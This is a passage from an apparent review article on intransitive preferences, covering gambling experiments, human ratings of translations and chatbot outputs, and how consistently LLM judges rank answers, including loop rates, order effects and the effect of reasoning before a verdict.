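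These group figures don't show whether everyone chose in loops now and then or a few people did so most of the time. To find out, Birnbaum ran a new experiment, published in 2021, with the four sets that had produced the most loops. In his version, one marble drawn from an urn decided both gambles, so X beat Y, Y beat Z, and Z beat X, each in two of the three colors. Twenty-four students worked through 30 short sessions online within two hours. Every problem came up twice per session, or 60 times. Birnbaum dropped two students whose answers were close to random.

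Seven of the remaining 22 students showed significant intransitive patterns at least part of the time, three in the predicted direction and four in the reverse. For these seven, the estimated share of intransitive preferences ranged from 8% to 95%. Only one student followed the likelier-winner rule throughout. For 20 of the 22, the most frequent pattern was a ranking, usually the one that puts the safest gamble first.

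Some of these loops are plain in the raw answers, without any model. In two of the four sets, one student chose in the predicted loop in 110 of 120 rounds. In the other two sets, the same student gave one particular ranking in 113 of 120. Another student mostly gave other patterns for 21 sessions, then changed, and chose in the predicted loop without a single exception in the last eight. Over the whole experiment, this second student's percentages for the set above were:

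- Y over X: 60%
- X over Z: 62%
- Y over Z: 100%

As Birnbaum points out, these figures satisfy the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity. They also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because 100% is higher than the other two percentages. A preference matrix can therefore pass all these tests of choice probabilities even when the person's choices are cyclic for more than a quarter of the experiment.

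Birnbaum's experiment only partly reproduced Butler and Pogrebna's results. In the same four sets, the predicted loop made up 11% of preferences in Butler and Pogrebna's data and 9% in Birnbaum's, but the reverse loop fell from 33% to 5%. In the set with X, Y and Z above, the reverse loop fell from 51% to 2%. Birnbaum suggests that the single marble, the length of the experiment or the different population of participants may explain the difference. The frequency of a particular loop can therefore differ greatly between experiments, even with the same prizes.

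In a 2015 experiment, Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie provoked preference loops by using unfamiliar attributes and missing information. Five of the 22 participants violated the triangle inequality in the predicted way. According to Birnbaum, a later true-and-error analysis found significant loops for the same five.

### How often each condition fails

The strong condition fails most often. In participant 1's table, all ten sets of three gambles violate both the strong and the moderate condition, and five also violate the weak one. For example, the participant chose c over d 80% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, but c over e only 60% of the time. All eight of Tversky's participants violate the strong condition at least once. Participant 8, who had no loops, violates it in three sets, although with 20 answers per pair, those violations could be due to chance.

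Tversky had selected these people for the tendency that produces such violations, so his results are weak evidence of how common the violations are among people in general. But participants' choices also violated strong stochastic transitivity in Tversky and Russo's experiment on rectangles and in the experiment on snacks, neither of which was designed to produce loops.

Violations of the weak condition and of the mixture model are much rarer:

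| Choices | Against the weak condition | Against any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's 8 selected participants | significant for 1, 3 or 5, depending on the test | significant for 1, borderline for 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 unselected students, Tversky's gambles | significant for none | significant for 1 |
| Four replications, by Bayes factors | strong evidence for over 20% | strong evidence for about 25% |

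Birnbaum tested for true preferences that form a loop within a session, so the 7 out of 22 people in his experiment don't belong in either column. Three of those seven satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly. His figure also comes from the four most loop-prone sets of gambles he could find in Butler and Pogrebna's data.

Together, the experiments provide fairly strong evidence that some people sometimes have intransitive preferences, but only weak evidence that many people do. Most participants had a majority ranking even for items that a researcher had designed to prevent one. For ordinary items, it is reasonable to start by assuming that one person's choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but not that they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

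### From gambles to text

The mechanism behind these loops could also operate on text. Tversky distinguished two ways to choose between options with several attributes. A chooser can give each option an overall value and compare the values, which always produces a ranking, or compare the options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages and disadvantages. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the second method is guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. A rater who lets style decide when the difference in accuracy is small, but puts accuracy first when it is large, violates this condition, as the gamblers did.

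Presentation may also affect how often loops occur. Tversky expected people to form an overall value for each option when they see the options one after the other, and to compare attribute by attribute when the information is organized by attribute. If he was right, raters who read two long answers in turn should produce fewer loops than raters who fill in a checklist comparing the answers on accuracy, clarity and tone. This is a guess from theory, since his experiments didn't vary the presentation this way.

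These percentages don't carry over to judgments of text. Tversky's gambles were evenly spaced, with a higher chance of winning always paired with a smaller prize, and he found fewer candidates for loops when he changed only the size of the steps. Answers to a prompt have no such spacing, and one answer is often better in every respect the rater cares about. Some judgments of text also have a correct answer, which gives raters a common order that choices between gambles lack.

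The methods are also hard to apply to text. People can judge the same two gambles 60 times because one set of small numbers looks much like another, but a reader is likely to recognize a pair of paragraphs the second time. Raters of text therefore tend to judge each pair once, so their data resemble May's more than Birnbaum's.

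## Human comparisons of model outputs

Testing transitivity on text requires at least three responses to one prompt and many direct comparisons of every pair. Few studies of human feedback collect such data, so most of the available evidence comes from comparisons of whole systems.

### What data could settle the matter

The number of judgements needed depends on how close the responses are. Toyoda simulates between 100 and 900 judgements per pair. At 300 per pair, three responses to one prompt make three pairs and need 900 judgements, so a study of 100 prompts needs 90,000. The judgements should come from many people if the question is about a population, and from one person if it is about that person.

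A dataset with one pair per prompt cannot reveal a preference loop, however large it is. If raters choose A over B 70% of the time for one prompt and C over D 60% of the time for another, Bradley-Terry scores of 0.85 for A, 0.41 for C, and 0 for B and D reproduce both figures. Scores can be fitted to any number of separate pairs in the same way, because there is no third comparison that could contradict the others.

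*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a large dataset for training reward models, asserts that human preferences are often intransitive. It describes cycles as clusters of conflicting labels over similar prompts and responses. These conflicts aren't cycles among the same three responses, and a rater may have a good reason to choose differently when the prompt changes. They can still be hard for a reward model to fit, because it tends to give similar texts similar scores.

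A rater who ranks five responses at once supplies ten pairwise preferences, and these cannot contain a loop because no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Numerical scores also rule out loops. With either format, a loop rate of zero within each rater follows from the form of the question and is not evidence of consistency.

Rankings from many raters can still reveal a majority cycle in the population, but some cycles arise by chance. If a very large number of raters rank three responses at random, their majorities form a cycle about 8.8% of the time, compared with 25% when a coin toss decides each pair. The 8.8% figure follows from the covariances in Liu and colleagues' proof.

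Existing datasets fall short in different ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used feedback datasets, so they use two less common ones, PRISM and PluriHarms. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on such ratings.) In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), some people were asked to repeat their choices, but between only two answers.

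| Data | What the raters did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Chose between two answers to their own prompt | A third answer to the same prompt |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chose between two answers; ten people did so again three days later | A third answer, and more repeats |
| PRISM | Gave answers numerical scores | Direct comparisons, since one set of scores can't form a loop |
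| PluriHarms | Scored how harmful prompts are | Any comparison of answers |
| Translation contests, 2010 and 2011 | Ranked up to five translations of a sentence | Separate comparisons, and enough repeats |

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, points out that three answers to a question are not always enough to test transitivity, because one may beat both of the others. The loop rates it reports are for GPT-4o, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 acting as judges, not for people.

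None of the datasets in the table can show how often people's preferences between single responses form a majority cycle. Other public collections, such as MultiPref, HelpSteer and the comparisons of summaries, would need the same check before anyone could conclude that no suitable data exist.

### Cycles in translation contests

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem before modern chatbots existed. In the yearly contest of the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), assessors ranked up to five translations of a sentence, with ties allowed. The organisers turned each ranking into pairwise results and pooled these across sentences and assessors.

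Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, checked the majority preferences in 25 tasks from 2010 and 2011 and found cycles in 16. All 16 were among the 17 tasks with between 8 and 25 systems. The other eight tasks had few systems, and two of them had only two, which cannot form a cycle. No single assessor's ranking could contain a cycle, so all these cycles came from pooling rankings.

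Lopez's hardest case was the 2010 French-English task, for which he saw no sensible way to order the systems. But chance could explain much of the conflict in his data. The task had about 28 judgements per pair, and the best possible ranking contradicted the majority on 24 pairs. The majority led by a single vote in 11 of those pairs, and by no more than six in any of them. A margin of six votes, such as 17 to 11, is common between two equally good systems.

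The only large task without a cycle, English-Czech in 2011, had about 325 judgements per pair, far more than any of the other 16. This is consistent with noise causing many of the cycles, but the task also had only ten systems and so fewer chances for a cycle.

*Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) compared ranking methods by how well they predicted held-out judgements. One kind of model gave each system a single average ability and added random variation. Another estimated each pair separately, so it could represent any cycle. The models with one ability per system predicted best on the 2010 and 2011 data, and on the 2012 data they tied for best with two simpler models based on each system's overall record. But Hopkins and May trained the models on at most 3,200 comparisons, which left few for each pair. Any real cycles were too weak to improve predictions with that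 much data.

Even a ranking without cycles can be arbitrary. In the English-Czech task, Hopkins and May found three systems so close in ability that any order among them would be acceptable. By 2015 the organisers of WMT were calling a total ranking "somewhat bogus", partly because of the cycles Lopez had found. They recalculated the ranks on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, discarded each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, and used the remaining ranges to sort the systems into groups.

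### How many loops disagreement would produce

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of how many circular triads to expect when the preferences behind them are transitive. Let the higher of two responses win with probability p, the same for every pair, and let all answers be independent. Two raters then agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

The share of circular triads under these assumptions is p(1 − p), which equals (1 − a)/2. Agreement of 80% implies 10% circular triads, and 60% implies 20%.

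Hopkins and May cite agreement of 65.8% among expert assessors in the 2010 contest and 46.6% among crowd workers. By the formula, the experts' figure implies 17% circular triads. But the assessors could also declare a tie, and it counts as a disagreement when one assessor declares a tie and another picks a winner. If one answer in ten is a tie, the same 65.8% implies about 10% circular triads among the answers that picked a winner, and if one in five is a tie, it implies 2%. The crowd workers' figure makes no sense without ties, because two raters with only two possible answers agree at least half the time on average. If one answer in ten is a tie, their figure implies 22% circular triads among the answers that picked a winner.

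These estimates also assume that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose A and B are equally good and both always beat C. Average agreement is 83%, for which the formula predicts 8% circular triads, but none can occur because C never wins. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs produce more circular triads than the formula predicts. Differences in taste also lower agreement without making any one rater's choices circular.

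### Unstable ratings

Asking the same person to judge the same pair twice helps distinguish that person's inconsistency from differences in taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people said whether one answer was much better or slightly better than the other, or about the same. When asked again three days later, they often didn't repeat their "slightly better" choices, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This gives a clearer signal, but it discards the close pairs, where circular triads are most likely.

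Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings reflect no real preference. They searched PRISM for pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly the same prompt and answer. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), and in 44 of those 136 the prompt and answer were identical. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attribute 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of any underlying preference and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. This classification is the researchers' own judgement and covers only ratings already known to conflict.

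In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, 16.7% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points lower on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that figure may be sampling variation, because removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts.

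These findings concern unstable ratings and do not measure cycles. A rater can be very unstable and still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, for example if each response has its own average score and the scores vary independently in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues' results are a reason to expect noisy choices, and therefore many circular triads by chance, but they are not a reason to expect majority cycles.

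### What the Arena votes show

Chatbot Arena comes much closer to the required data if the items are whole models, because many pairs of models have hundreds of votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) analysed 244,978 Arena comparisons of 57 models. It checked whether fitted rankings kept the order A, B, C for triples in which model A won most of its comparisons with B, and B won most of its comparisons with C. The Bradley-Terry ranking did so in 77.29% of triples.

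That percentage measures how well a ranking method reproduces the majority preferences, not the share of triples in which the votes are transitive. It depends on the method, since on the same votes the Elo rating system kept the order in 68.24% of triples and two other methods did so in 56.54% and 51.38%. Votes without a single cycle could still give a low figure if the method ranked many pairs against the majority.

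An appendix to the same paper reports that the majority votes themselves form 393 cycles of three models. That is about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible triples of 57 models, or somewhat more if some pairs were never compared. If coin tosses decided every majority, there would be about 7,300 cycles. In SLAM, a smaller dataset with 11 models, Daynauth and colleagues found cycles in 19 of 165 triples, or 11.5%. But SLAM has only about 52 comparisons per pair. If the better model had a 58% chance of winning each comparison, the observed majorities would form cycles in about 11% of triples even though the true preferences had none.

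Daynauth and colleagues use Kendall's test to argue that the inconsistencies in both datasets are insignificant. But the test's baseline is coin tossing, so it rules out only purely random voting.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a loop among three low-ranked models in an early Arena release of 33,000 conversations. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) report another from questions about images, where Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. They read this loop directly from the observed win rates, so it could be due to chance. In each dataset they examined, one model still beat all the others, so a loop among lower-ranked models need not leave the best model in doubt.

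### Closely related models

The Arena evidence against the strong condition is better than the evidence for cycles. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to test whether Bradley-Terry scores predict the results between related models. They changed the formula so that the log-odds of A over B are k(s(A) − s(B)), where k is 1 for unrelated models and can take other values for relatives. They sorted the pairs by public information about each model's origins before looking at any votes. The estimates were:

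| Relation between the two models | k |
|---|---|
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 |
| Different sizes of one generation | 1.26 |
| Different versions of one model | 1.37 |

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decided votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The corrected-typo example shows the same pattern, in which small differences affect the choice more when two items are otherwise alike. A hypothetical unrelated model exactly as strong as Llama 3 8B would tie with it and lose to Llama 3 70B 60.3% of the time, but the strong condition would require at least 64.7%. The basic models of Ameli and colleagues can't reproduce this pattern because they assume the strong condition.

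The weak and moderate conditions still hold. Whatever the value of k, the model with the higher score wins more than half the time, so the scores still give the majority ranking. The moderate condition holds because the distances in Halff's formula, here 1/k, satisfy the triangle inequality. They range from 0.73 to 1, so the sum of any two is greater than any other distance.

The size of the effect depends partly on how one treats ties. The value for versions of one model falls from 1.37 to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. A newer set of votes on 53 models gives estimates in the same direction but with wide margins of error.

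This formula can't represent a majority cycle, so its good fit doesn't rule one out. However, Bakshi and colleagues report that models built to represent cycles were almost no better at predicting unseen votes. This is the best evidence so far that cycles play little part in the overall Arena results, though a few real cycles among thousands of triples would hardly affect average accuracy.

### How averaging over prompts changes the picture

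Overall preferences between models can form a cycle even if voters have a clear order on every kind of prompt. Suppose a third of prompts ask for code, a third for poems and a third for translations, and voters always rank three models A > B > C on code, B > C > A on poems and C > A > B on translations. Then A beats B on two thirds of all prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. This is the same cycle as in Condorcet's paradox, with kinds of prompt in place of groups of voters.

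Averaging across prompts can also hide a cycle. For example, on half of all prompts, A might beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 60% of the time. On the other half, A might beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each 70% of the time. The combined figures would be 65% for A over B, 65% for B over C and 55% for A over C, which satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. They would show the cycle if the first kind of prompt made up more than two thirds of the total.

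The mix of prompts can also differ between pairs. Suppose voters rank the models A, B, C on code and C, B, A on poems. If they mostly ask for code when shown A with B or B with C, but for poems when shown A with C, their votes form a cycle that a common mix of prompts would not produce. To check whether such differences explained their results, Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the votes for each pair to a common mix, and their estimates of k barely changed. A cycle in Arena votes would need the same check before anyone could attribute it to voters' preferences.

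## Language models as judges of model outputs

Judge models can supply direct comparisons of three or more responses to the same prompt, which most human feedback lacks. Published tests of judge models report violation rates from 0% to more than 80%, but much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted.

### The AlpacaEval experiment

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 prompts, including search questions and coding problems, on which a judge model compares the answers of different systems. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge the answers of 20 systems. For each prompt, the researchers read the probability of each verdict from the judge, twice with the answers in each order, and averaged the four values to get p(A,B).

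They then chose four sets of three systems and checked, prompt by prompt, whether the judge's three preferences were transitive. The table gives the share of prompts on which they were not, first when near-even results count as ties and then when they don't:

| Systems | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
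| A far ahead, B and C close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A and B close, C far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The figures with ties are the paper's main result. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates of 21 to 23% don't show that it was guessing, even though coin tosses make 25% of triads circular, because that baseline assumes that every comparison has a winner. Xu and colleagues call a pair tied if p(A,B) is between 0.475 and 0.525, and they count a prompt as non-transitive if no ranking, ties allowed, fits the three results. Three pairs with three possible results each give 27 combinations, of which 14 fit no ranking. (Two of the 14 that the paper lists are transitive, apparently because of misprints.) If wins, losses and ties were equally likely, 52% of prompts would be non-transitive.

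Only two of the 14 combinations are loops. The other 12 involve ties, and some of those can arise from transitive preferences. Suppose the judge chooses A over B with probability 0.52, B over C with 0.52 and A over C with 0.54. These probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model almost exactly. But under the rule, the first two are ties and the third is a win, so the prompt counts as non-transitive.

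Without the tie rule, only majority cycles in the judge's estimated preferences remain, and these violate weak stochastic transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo produced them on 2 to 23 of the 805 prompts, depending on which systems were compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 2 to 16. Both judges' rates are below 3%, far less than the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each preference.

A low rate of cycles doesn't make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that it has other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which remain after averaging over the two answer orders. A judge that always chose the longer answer, for example, would never produce a cycle.

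The paper also uses a graded measure to distinguish slight inconsistency from outright contradiction. For each of the three pairs, it uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict the judge's probability from the other two. It then compares the predicted and observed probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ more. The score is the average divergence over the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.26 to 0.27.

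This tests the Bradley-Terry form, so even a judge whose choices satisfy the strong condition can get a high score. Suppose a judge chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability 0.99. Since A and B do equally well against C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the judge will choose A over B with probability 0.50, far from the actual 0.99. With natural logarithms, this judge would score 0.13, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo.

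### Order effects

Most of GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations occurred on prompts where its preference depended on which answer came first. In the test with three close systems, swapping the order changed none of its three pairwise preferences on 217 of the 805 prompts. Its preferences were non-transitive on only one of those 217 prompts (0.5%), compared with 67 of the other 588 (11%). GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its preference with the order for at least one pair on more than 96% of prompts.

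An order effect can produce such violations even when the judge has one fixed score for each answer. Suppose a judge gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, adds 1.5 to whichever answer comes first, and picks the higher total. A beats B when A comes first (3.5 to 1) but loses when B comes first (2.5 to 2), so the researcher records a tie. B and C tie for the same reason. A beats C in both orders because the difference of 2 is larger than the bonus. The results are then A tied with B, B tied with C, and A above C, which counts as a violation.

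The comparison of 0.5% with 11% doesn't isolate the order effect. On prompts where the judge's preference stays the same in both orders, the answers probably also differ more in quality, and larger differences make violations rarer regardless of order. Xu and colleagues conclude that order effects are not the only cause of violations, because a few remain without them. For these three systems and the standard prompt, that conclusion depends on a single case.

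Averaging verdicts over both orders of each pair reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17 to 44% compared with showing each pair once in a random order. GPT-3.5-Turbo had slightly more violations after averaging, because its opposite verdicts in the two orders averaged to about one half and became ties.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

AlpacaEval ranks systems by how often they beat a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, which takes much less computation than comparing every pair of systems. To see whether the choice of baseline matters, Xu and colleagues compared all 20 systems with one another, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and averaging over prompts. They found no majority cycle. But when they made each system the baseline in turn, only 20% of the systems had the same position in all 20 rankings, and pairs of rankings agreed on an average of 61% of positions.

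These findings are compatible because the absence of a majority cycle establishes only the weak condition. For every baseline to give the same order, a system that beats another must also do at least as well as it against every third system, which is Ryan's substitution rule and so requires the strong condition. Here is an invented example in which the weak condition holds and the strong one fails:

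| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| **B** | 0.48 | – | 0.74 |
| **C** | 0.30 | 0.26 | – |

The majority relation ranks the systems A, B, C. Using A or B as the baseline also puts A above B, but using C as the baseline puts B first, because B beats C more often than A does.

The paper's own example is milder. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 0.50 but beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. The strong condition fails if the tie is exact, but if GPT-4-Turbo's true win rate against GPT-4o was 0.501, it holds and only the Bradley-Terry model fails.

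The instability is also smaller than the agreement figure suggests. Agreement on 61% of positions means about eight of 20 systems moved, which four swaps between neighbors could produce. A win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to about 0.018, so closely matched systems could swap places by chance even if the strong condition held.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every system with every other in a round-robin, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena's, after adjusting for judges' preference for long answers. The Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% with the single baseline to 96.4% with the round-robin, and the Kendall correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Kendall's coefficient is based on the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so the number of reversed pairs fell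 from 17 to 13. The length adjustment had a much larger effect, cutting AlpacaEval's reversed pairs from 35 to 17.

A round-robin compares each new system with every system already on the list, which requires many comparisons. The paper's alternative matches the new system with a few opponents close to its estimated strength, so the number of opponents grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the round-robin's did.

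The absence of cycles also depended partly on averaging. When each comparison used one random order and one call to the judge, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

### Why the published percentages differ so much

Other studies use measures that produce much larger numbers from similar behavior. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts the sets of four or five answers that contain at least one contradiction, either a loop or a conflict involving ties. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts individual answers instead. It reports the share of all answers that belong to a group of three or more in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other, excluding groups where everything ties. Both studies record a tie when swapping the order of the two answers changes the verdict.

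Suppose a judge compares seven answers and ranks them from 1 to 7 without contradiction, except that its verdict between the first and the third changes with the order. That one unstable verdict gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sets of three that form a loop | 0 of 35 (0%) |
| Sets of three with any contradiction, ties included | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Sets of five with any contradiction (Wang and colleagues) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
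| Answers in a group joined by such chains (Yu and colleagues) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

Wang and colleagues found a contradiction in 24.3% of the sets of five with GPT-4o as the judge, 15.2% with Llama 3.1 70B, and 54.7% with the small Llama 3.2 3B. These figures are less alarming given that each set of five contains ten sets of three. GPT-4o's 24.3% would correspond to just under 3% of the sets of three if contradictions were independent, or somewhat more if they cluster. By Yu and colleagues' measure, the rate was 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, and 79 to 83% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

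*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the share of randomly chosen sets of five items that contain no cycle. Of the 1,024 possible results for five items, 120 contain no cycle, so random judgments would be free of cycles about 12% of the time. When ten models judged which of two summaries was more coherent, between 82.5% and 96.2% of their sets were free of cycles. The models scored similarly when ordering events by time. Their scores ranged more widely, from 68.1% to 95.1%, when they judged how relevant documents were to a search query.

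The same study also measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. This score can be low even when the transitivity score is high. Mistral 7B had no cycle in 95.1% of the sets of summaries, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 59.9% of pairs. An order effect can also hide intransitivity. If the researcher shows each pair only in the order of a fixed list, a judge that always picks the first answer will reproduce the list and score 100% on transitivity.

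### Newer judges

Later studies have tested newer models than GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, though none of those described here used a flagship model released in 2026. The most recent, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), tested six small models as judges, including the nano and mini versions of GPT-5.4, on two collections of 200 texts written by people. The judges compared school reading passages for ease of understanding and student essays for quality, and they saw each pair in both orders.

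None of the six judges produced a loop in either collection, but the reported percentages suggest that each is based on fewer than 250 sets of three, too few to rule out a true loop rate of about 1%. Contradictions involving ties were common. In the most common kind, which the order bonus produces, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. This occurred in 3.6 to 13.8% of sets for five of the judges and 27 to 29% for Gemma 3 4B, which gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22 to 34% of pairs. Judges whose verdicts depended more often on order also tended to produce more contradictions (a correlation of 0.93).

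*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested four somewhat older judges on AI-written summaries of 30 documents, with eight summaries per document. When the judges compared coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the sets of three summaries formed loops. Yet 33 to 50% of the documents had at least one loop, and for fluency up to 66.7% did. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that a low average hides unreliable cases. Part of the gap is expected, because eight summaries form 56 sets of three, and if each set had an independent 1% chance of forming a loop, 43% of documents would contain at least one. But for one document, 30.4% of the sets judged by Mistral Small formed loops, more than coin tosses would produce on average, so some documents are clearly much harder to judge than others.

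The highest loop rates come from *LFQA-HP-1M*, the dataset of long answers, where GPT-4o had 4.7%, Llama 4 had 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 had 15.3%. These rates exclude sets that the paper calls untestable, such as those in which the middle answer of the chain beats both others. Excluding these sets raises the rates because they can't be loops. Picking winners at random would produce loops in at least a third of the remaining sets, compared with a quarter of all sets.

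| Judges | Items | Sets of three that form a loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo (Xu and colleagues) | Answers to prompts | 0.3–2.9% |
| Four models from 2024 and 2025 (Gupta and Kumar) | Summaries, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 (*LFQA-HP-1M*) | Long answers | 4.7–15.3%, some sets left out |
| Six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini (Brocai and Becker) | Texts by people | 0.0% |

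The table doesn't show a trend over time, because the items changed along with the judges. Judges seem to be much less consistent when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* with 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different strength, and in the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency was about three times as high in the hard version. Even the two best judges changed their preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases when the order of the two answers was swapped.

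Their second measure is the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 (15 pairs in both orders), that must change to give a consistent ranking. When people judged the difficult answers, this number was 6.5. But people gave inconsistent verdicts in the two orders for 33.2% of the pairs, or about five pairs per question, and each of those pairs requires at least one change. Inconsistency within single pairs therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the human total.

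Pokharel and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that weaker judges are more intransitive. This is broadly true of the models here, but GPT-4o had more contradictions than Llama 3.1 70B in Wang and colleagues' data, and Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than the larger Gemma 2 27B.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Developers often ask a judge to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In Xu and colleagues' test with three close systems, this made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to presentation order but raised the number of prompts with non-transitive judgments from 68 to 153. Without the tie rule, the number still rose from 23 to 47. In Liu and colleagues' logical-consistency study, written reasoning lowered the share of summary sets judged without cycles for all ten models. The share fell from 88.3% to 42.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 93.1% to 79.4% for DeepSeek's chat model.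 But the DeepSeek model agreed with human ratings slightly more often when it reasoned (74.9% of pairs against 72.7%).

Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may lead a judge to apply a different standard to each comparison. If it focuses on accuracy for one pair and on style for the next, its verdicts can form a loop, as those of May's students did when they weighed looks against wealth. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The way preferences are measured may also contribute. A judge that answers immediately can give A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, which average to a clear preference of 0.6. After writing out an argument, the judge is likely to be almost certain in each order, so if the two verdicts are opposite, they average to about one half and count as a tie.

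Giving the judge a fixed standard, which should help if shifting standards are the problem, reduced inconsistency in two studies. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist for each prompt, violations fell only from 68 to 64. Feng and colleagues had better results when the judge wrote its own grading criteria, which reduced inconsistency between presentation orders by 16.1% and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make the judgments consistent by 11.0%. Deeper reasoning also improved consistency slightly in their study, contrary to the two older studies, perhaps because their judges included newer models trained to reason. Such training doesn't always help, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B, had contradictions in 64.0% of Wang and colleagues' sets of five, compared with 37.0% for Llama 3.1 8B itself.

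### Removing violations

Most contradictions involve ties, so Wang and colleagues remove many contradictions by using the judge's probabilities to break ties. For each pair, they add the probabilities of each verdict (A wins, B wins or a tie) across both orders and choose the verdict with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.90 probability of winning and B 0.05 when A comes first, but gives A 0.40 and B 0.50 when B comes first. The usual rule records a tie because the two verdicts differ. With Wang and colleagues' method, the totals are 1.30 for A and 0.55 for B, so A wins.

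Breaking ties with the judge's probabilities reduced the share of sets of five with a contradiction from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some rise in agreement was likely anyway, because the scoring marks every tie as wrong when the reference names a winner, so even a random guess would sometimes gain a point. The drop in contradictions is more informative, because if the probabilities contained no real information about tied pairs, breaking the ties would have replaced many of the contradictions with loops.

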